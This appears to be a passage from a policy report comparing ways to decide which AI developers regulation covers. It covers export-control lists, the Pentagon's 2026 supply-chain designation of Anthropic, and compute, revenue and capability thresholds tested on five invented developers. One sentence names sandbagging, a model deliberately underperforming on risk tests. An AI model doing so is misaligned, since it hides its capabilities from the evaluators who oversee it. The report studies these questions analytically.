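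Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 openly and legally, whereas a smuggler gets a chip that needs a licence into China without one, perhaps by naming a false buyer in another country. A better technical measure can deal with a redesigned chip but not with smuggling, which officials have to fight by checking buyers and shipments. A stricter limit may even make smuggling more profitable, because the chips that remain legal are worse.

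### Trusted buyers

The Validated End-User programme, which began in 2007, lets an approved foreign company receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. A committee of officials from several departments considers whether the company does only civilian work, has obeyed export rules and can meet the programme's conditions. The company must keep records, report important changes and accept visits from US officials. In 2024 the bureau extended the programme to data centres, which must also describe their customers and their physical and computer security.

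This combines a record test and a maturity test, with a clear reward for passing. The committee must agree unanimously to approve a company, but a majority can remove it. Officials can remove a company even if it has kept to the conditions. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the status from Chinese factories owned by Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chip makers. It wanted to put them on a par with competitors that needed licences, and did not accuse them of misconduct.

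The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, would have made trusted status much more important. It sorted countries into three groups and created two kinds of approved company:

- A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" status and build data centres in most of the world. It could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside those countries, and at most 7% in any one of the others.
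- A company based in most other countries could apply for "national" status, which would let it buy up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

A universal company with a million chips could therefore have placed up to 250,000 of them outside the United States and its close allies, but no more than 70,000 in any one country there. Approval depended on security as well as nationality, but a company based outside the United States and its close allies could not have obtained universal status, however good its security.

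In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and offended countries in the second group. A company that had spent months preparing an application would have gained nothing from that work, a risk with any status that depends on current policy.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 sorts data centres by their customers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Such companies had been able to rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing any, because the technical limits restrict where a chip goes but not who uses it remotely. The rule addresses this weakness, but data centre operators will need to know who their customers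 are, and a Chinese company could try to hide its identity by using a foreign intermediary.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that can receive specified American goods only if the exporter has a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security often presumes it will refuse. Officials may add an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests. The bureau's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), changed the list as well as the limits on chips. A year later the bureau added 13 more entities because of their work on chips and AI.

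Listing a company can cover cases that no technical limit would. A chip that is harmless in most hands might help a weapons laboratory, and officials can restrict the laboratory without restricting the chip. But "foreign policy interests" is a very broad standard, and a company may first learn of its listing when the government publishes it. A majority of the committee can add a company to the list, while removal requires a unanimous vote. For trusted buyers, adding a company requires a unanimous vote and removing one requires a majority, so both programmes require more votes to ease restrictions on a company than to tighten them.

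### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most companies on such lists are foreign, but in March 2026 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) designated the American company Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and had given the company a security clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

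The government argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military acts within the law, and that a commander can't rely on a tool that may refuse an order. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government added that AI models are opaque, so a supplier with strong views could build hidden limits into a later version.

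Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI's abilities when they wrote surveillance law. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not change it, turn it off or see how the Pentagon used it. The Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the operation, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

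In negotiating the contract, the Pentagon was entitled to seek a product without these restrictions, and Anthropic could reasonably refuse to sell one. The lawsuits concerned whether the government could also classify the company as a security risk.

### Two courts and two laws

The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In August 2026, federal judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim about the first law. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

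Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the memo after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, but Lin thought it had not proved this.

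The challenge under the second law went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its conclusion. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

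Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. The law at issue in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority in the Washington case read "manipulate" to include openly controlling what a product does, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about hostile actors who use deception. In Henderson's view, the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

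The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, so the wording doesn't explain everything. Lin viewed the action as punishment, based on the emails and the timing. The appeals court deferred more to the Pentagon on national security and viewed it as a contract dispute. The evidence for retaliation is strong, since the memo lists the company's public statements among its reasons. But the Pentagon could also have had a real concern about reliability, and the appeals court's examples of blocked tasks support that.

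The appeals ruling still stood in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

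### Judging risk without rewarding favour

The designation concerned risk to military operations, not risk to the public, and the same conduct can reduce one while increasing the other. A developer that refuses to let its model control weapons may protect bystanders from the model's mistakes but leave a commander without a tool. An AI law that classified developers by how "trustworthy" they were would therefore have to specify what officials should trust them to do.

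Published criteria are not enough by themselves, as the rules behind these lists show:

| List | What officials must find | Can the company respond first? | Who hears a challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to think the company has acted, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests | No | Mainly the committee that controls the list |
| Supply-chain risk, law at issue in California | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The law doesn't require it, but Lin held that the Constitution did | A federal trial court |
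| Supply-chain risk, law at issue in Washington | Any person may sabotage or manipulate certain information technology | Yes, unless national security is urgent | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Each list has a written standard, but none is measurable like the colours the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives reactors. Trust can't be judged entirely by numbers, but officials can still show that they are judging risk by applying the same standard to every company. The government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left Anthropic's attitude as the main difference. In April 2026 officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity. This isn't a contradiction, because using a model to find software flaws differs from relying on it in combat, but the government offered no evidence to explain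 the difference.

It also matters who assesses the evidence and when. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government replied that a reorganisation had given Michael's office responsibility for AI. Even if that is right, a negotiator has an interest in pressuring the other side, and an assessment by someone else would have been more convincing.

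The laws on supply-chain risk require officials to conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In California, Lin found that Hegseth had asserted this without discussing any alternatives. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. The government answered that this would not stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. That concern is fair, but it justifies restricting that work, not banning all business between contractors and Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that ban.

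If Anthropic had been able to respond before the decision, it might have corrected a factual mistake. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic explained in court that it had no access to delivered models. The appeals court in Washington had recently upheld this right to respond first for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Lin explained that the ruling requires the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and hear from the company before deciding, unless it can show a particular need for urgency.

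A later appeal offers weaker protection. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, and it did not rule until September. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might not have survived that long, even if it had eventually won.

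## The same five developers under each test

Fixed tests leave officials less discretion than the lists of companies do, but different tests often cover different developers. The five invented developers below illustrate this. All of them sell in both the EU and the United States, and the sums given cover the past three years, spread evenly across them.

- A trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, earned $20 billion and spent $15 billion on AI.
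- B trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $2 billion, mostly investors' money, but earned only $10 million.
- C earned $300 million. It distilled another company's model into its own, using 5 × 10^25 operations, and nearly matched the best models.
- D makes a small program that looks for disease in scans, and has repeatedly had to recall its products.
- E took an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change, and trained it further with 10% of the original compute. If the original took 9.5 × 10^25 operations, E added 9.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.045 × 10^26.

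The FRONTIER Act column gives the result if Congress passed the bill unchanged.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Capability threshold | Record or maturity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model with systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | Probably covered | Unknown |
| B | Model with systemic risk | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Probably covered | Unknown, with little record to judge |
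| C | Model with systemic risk, unless C rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Unknown |
| D | Probably a high-risk system, from August 2028 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably the strictest treatment |
| E | Normally no duties for the model | Probably not covered | Unclear | Depends on test results | Unknown |

### B has the money but not the revenue

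Developer A is in the top category under every test. Its revenue averages about $6.7 billion a year, far above SB 53's threshold of $500 million, and both its revenue and its spending put it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

B used two-thirds as much compute as A, and the EU puts both models in the same category. In the United States, most of A's duties don't apply to B. B's $2 billion of spending is twice what the FRONTIER Act's middle tier requires, but B would need over $40 million more in revenue to enter that tier. New York would treat all five developers as California does. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, found the two laws' scope identical, except that New York exempts academic research at universities and requires a connection to the state.

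A test based only on spending wouldn't necessarily cover B either. B spends about $667 million a year, below the $1 billion in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. California's AB 1, with its threshold of $100 million a year, would almost certainly cover it. So would the proposed California ballot initiative, because B meets two of its conditions, on fundraising and research spending.

B's duties under the FRONTIER Act are partly unclear. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, every frontier developer's report on a new model must include the risk assessments it conducted under its safety framework, but only large developers need a framework. B could probably leave that part of the report empty, though a regulator might argue that B had to assess the risks anyway. SB 53 avoids the problem by listing the two tiers' reporting duties separately.

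The EU result depends on B offering its model to others. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover a model used internally if it is essential to a service for customers or affects people's rights. If B stopped selling the model and used it only for its own research, it might have no duties under the AI Act.

### C's distilled model

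C is covered in the EU because its own training used five times the threshold, even without counting the parent model's. It could try to rebut the presumption, because its model is slightly behind the most advanced ones. But C's duties continue while the Commission decides, and the Commission will consider how far the model is above the threshold. C can't rely on good safeguards, because the Commission doesn't accept them as a reason to reclassify a model.

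Under both American texts, C's model is below 10^26 operations. Neither text mentions distillation, and the parent's training doesn't seem to count, since C trained a new model instead of modifying the parent. Adding back the compute that distillation saved would raise the total to 1.25 × 10^26 operations if the saving was 2.5-fold. With the tenfold adjustment from Pistillo and Villalobos, the total would be 5 × 10^26, more than A's.

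According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered smaller models derived from large ones, but only if the developer had spent more than $100 million on compute. C's training cost about $35 million at the price used earlier, so that version probably would not have covered C either.

The FRONTIER Act might apply to C's next model in an emergency. An order against the parent model would normally cover any later model trained largely on the parent's outputs, but it is unclear whether officials could use the order to stop a company like C, which has no connection with the parent's developer.

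### D's recalls count for nothing

D's program is too specialised for any of the rules on general-purpose models. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a model's compute matters only if the model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The European Commission's guidelines likewise exclude a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 operations, although that is ten times their usual threshold for a general-purpose model.

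Medical device law applies to D in both places. D's program also becomes a high-risk AI system in the EU in August 2028 if it needs an outside assessment as a medical device. D's recall history doesn't affect that classification.

A record test would probably put D in its strictest category. But recalls are ambiguous evidence, because a company that looks hard for faults may recall more products than one that ignores complaints. A regulator would need to know who found each fault, how long the company took to act, and whether the same fault came back.

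### Who trained E's model?

In the EU, E is below the one-third threshold for modifiers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But the threshold is only a guide to the real test, which is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If E used its 10% to remove the model's safeguards, it might become a provider under that test. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court would make the final decision.

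SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model in nearly the same way, by adding the compute used in the original training to that used in any later fine-tuning. E's model passes the 10^26 threshold. The two differ on who counts as its developer. The text of SB 53 on AGORA seems to count only the company's own compute, and E used less than a tenth of the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act instead covers a company that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. This could mean the company's own compute or the model's total. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan supports the broader reading, the model's total, since it counts the original training run and then covers any entity that has trained "such a model". The definition also refers to a "subsection (l)" that doesn't exist. This presumably means the twelfth definition, since l is the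 twelfth letter, but that doesn't settle whose compute counts.

On the broader reading, the company that did over 90% of the training has no duties, because its model used less than 10^26 operations. E has to publish a report and faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it doesn't. E could avoid this requirement by fine-tuning with 5% of the original model's training compute instead of 10%, which would bring the total to 9.975 × 10^25 operations.

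Other proposed rules would also leave E out. Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning at 15% of the original compute, and E used 10%. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have covered someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, over three times what E used. Yet fine-tuning on E's scale can matter, since much smaller amounts of extra training have greatly improved performance on some tasks.

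### Which capabilities count

A capability threshold can be relative or absolute. Brundage and colleagues use a relative one, which covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They also count a company as a developer if it significantly extends an existing model. E might therefore be covered if its fine-tuning worked well, although their proposal focuses on models whose weights are not public. The biology thresholds in company safety frameworks are absolute, because they depend on what a model could help someone do.

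A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable. But a model can fall below it when competitors improve, even though the model is as dangerous as it was at release. An absolute threshold continues to cover that model, along with a growing number of others.

The table's capability column also depends on somebody setting the threshold for all five developers. At present, companies mostly set their own, so C could choose one that its model didn't reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies' frameworks vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk.

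### Staying just below a size threshold

A company slightly above a threshold can comply with the rule or pay to stay below it. Compliance costs are hard to estimate. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a rule proposed in 2024 that would have required quarterly reports from developers above a compute threshold. Officials expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. That is about $34,000 a year per company at $101 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers. The head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500.

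That rule asked for less than SB 53 asks of large developers, so suppose that full compliance costs $3 million a year. A company would stay below SB 53's revenue threshold if:

(expected revenue − $500 million) × profit margin < cost of compliance

If the company makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, turning away $4 million of sales costs it $1.6 million. A company expecting $504 million would therefore rather stay below the threshold. The break-even point is $3 million ÷ 0.4, or $7.5 million above the threshold, so only companies expecting between $500 million and $507.5 million have a reason to limit their sales.

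Delaying sales is cheaper than losing them. Moving $4 million of revenue from December to January costs about $30,000 in interest at 9% a year, and keeps the company out of the upper tier for another year. Accounting rules usually tie revenue to delivery, so the company would have to delay delivery as well as billing. This works only briefly for a growing company, because next year's revenue will be higher. It would hardly work at all under the FRONTIER Act, which recalculates a 36-month total every month.

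The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold has a different weakness. Suppose B's sales were about to reach $52 million over three years. At the same profit margin, giving up slightly more than $2 million of sales would cost B about $800,000, which is little for a company that spends $2 billion, and B would avoid the annual audit, the safety framework and the reports on internal use. B might still prefer to grow, but the rule rewards it for keeping a powerful model in-house, where outsiders know least about it.

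### Staying just below a compute threshold

A company that trains with less compute gets a weaker model, but it also saves money. It would stay below the threshold if:

profit lost from a weaker model < cost of compliance + computing saved

Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $77 million. Cutting it to just under 10^26 saves $7 million. With the relationship between compute and pretraining loss that Pistillo and Villalobos use, the loss would rise by:

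1.1^0.15 − 1 ≈ 1.4%

That is less than the 2% change they treat as clearly detectable. By staying below the threshold, the company would save $7 million on computing and $3 million on compliance. If the slightly weaker model earned $4 million less, the company would still gain $6 million.

A company planning 2 × 10^26 operations would have to halve its training run to stay within the threshold, which would raise the model's loss by about 11%. It would save $70 million on computing, but a leading laboratory could lose far more in sales with a model that much weaker. Simply cutting computation is therefore attractive mainly for training runs planned near the threshold.

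Better engineering makes a compute threshold easier to avoid. Pistillo and Villalobos expect expanding a smaller model to save at least 20% of the computing. A 20% saving would cut a planned 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.6 × 10^25 without weakening the model, so the company would avoid the rule and save almost $17 million. Staying below a compute threshold can therefore increase profit, unlike staying below a revenue threshold, which usually reduces it.

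Compliance costs matter more when the threshold is low. A run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations costs $7.7 million, so the same $3 million of compliance would add 39% to the cost of training, compared with 4% for a run ten times as large. A lower threshold therefore covers more capable models like C's, but gives small developers a stronger reason to stay just below it.

### What each test rewards

| Test | Moves it rewards | What makes them harder |
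|---|---|---|
| Use | Describing a product as narrower than it is | Looking at the consequences of a failure |
| Training compute | Shrinking or distilling a model; relabelling some of the computing | Counting reused models; checking records from cloud companies |
| Measured capability | Testing less, or testing badly | Outside testers with full access |
| Size | Splitting the firm; delaying revenue | Counting affiliates; using several years of figures |
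| Record | Reporting fewer incidents | Inspectors on site; protection for whistleblowers |
| Maturity | Writing better documents | Asking for decisions that safety evidence changed |

The European Commission's guidelines leave some room for developers to relabel computing so that it doesn't count. They exclude computing used for evaluations, for failed experiments in generating data, for auxiliary models used in training, and for generating training data that is publicly accessible. On a literal reading, a developer could lower its total by publishing the text that its models wrote for training.

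Splitting a company wastes money and may let it escape some duties, but it doesn't hide what the company's models can do. Testing less or reporting fewer incidents does more harm, because it deprives regulators, customers and the company itself of information they need. Capability and record tests therefore need more outside checking than a size test, even if developers try to game all three equally often.

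### Requiring both conditions, or only one

Lawmakers can combine tests to correct for their errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 risky developers and 100 harmless ones. Each of two tests covers 80% of the risky developers and 20% of the harmless ones, and the tests make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Risky developers covered | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
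| One test alone | 8 | 20 |
| Both conditions required | 6.4 | 4 |
| Either condition sufficient | 9.6 | 36 |

A test that requires both conditions wrongly covers far fewer developers but wrongly exempts more. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require both for their upper tiers, so a startup that trains one large model avoids the heaviest duties. B avoids them for the same reason, and C avoids them because it fails the compute test.

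Making either condition sufficient has the opposite effect. A rule that covered any developer with either a model above 10^26 operations or a general-purpose model within a year of the best would include A, B and probably C. It would also cover harmless models that meet only one condition. The EU limits both errors by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold and letting providers rebut the presumption that applies above it. This creates more work for officials and more disputes, which companies can win, as MetLife did when it challenged its designation.

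Combining tests helps less if they measure much the same thing. Compute, revenue and research spending all depend heavily on money, so tests based on them tend to miss the same developers. All three would miss D, and so would a fourth measure of wealth. Adding a test of capability or past conduct helps more, because its result can differ from the others for a reason related to risk.

### One test as trigger, another for content

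A law can use a simple test to decide which developers it covers and a more accurate one to decide what they must do. The EU does this with A, B and C. Its rules cover them because of their compute, and the results of their risk assessments then determine which safeguards they need.

This design reduces the harm from over-inclusion. The developer of a large but harmless model has to do some tests and paperwork, but the results can justify lighter safeguards. The design doesn't help when the trigger misses a model, because nobody then has to run the second test. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, C would never have to do a risk assessment.

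It also adds the errors of the second test, such as careless testing by the developer or sandbagging by the model. The second test has to suit the duty it controls. The FDA's trial with medical software suggests that a maturity test is a poor basis for exempting a model from testing. Such a test is a better basis for deciding how closely to watch a company's security or its internal use of models.

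The trigger will also go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and recommends that lawmakers be able to change the metric as well as the number. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds can only rise, so officials couldn't adjust them to cover C.

### Using a record only to adjust scrutiny

Officials can also use a developer's record to decide how often to inspect it, but not whether the law covers it. The NRC treats reactors roughly this way, and the FRONTIER Act includes a limited version of this approach for very large developers.

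Suppose a regulator has 10,000 inspection hours a year for ten developers. It could guarantee each one 700 hours and give the remaining 3,000 to those with the worst records. This wastes less time on careful developers than equal inspections would, and a new company without a record still gets its 700 hours. If a developer's good record is misleading, the regulator will still have spent 700 hours inspecting it.

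The main error this adds is false reassurance. If serious incidents happen independently and a careless developer averages two a year, it has a 13.5% chance (e^−2) of having none in a given year. One clean year is therefore weak evidence that a developer is careful, even if it reports every incident. A good rating can also make officials slower to act on warning signs, as happened at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank.

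A guaranteed minimum of inspections limits that error only if inspectors look for problems the record doesn't contain, and recognise them. Adjusting scrutiny also can't help with a company the law doesn't cover, such as D under either American AI text.
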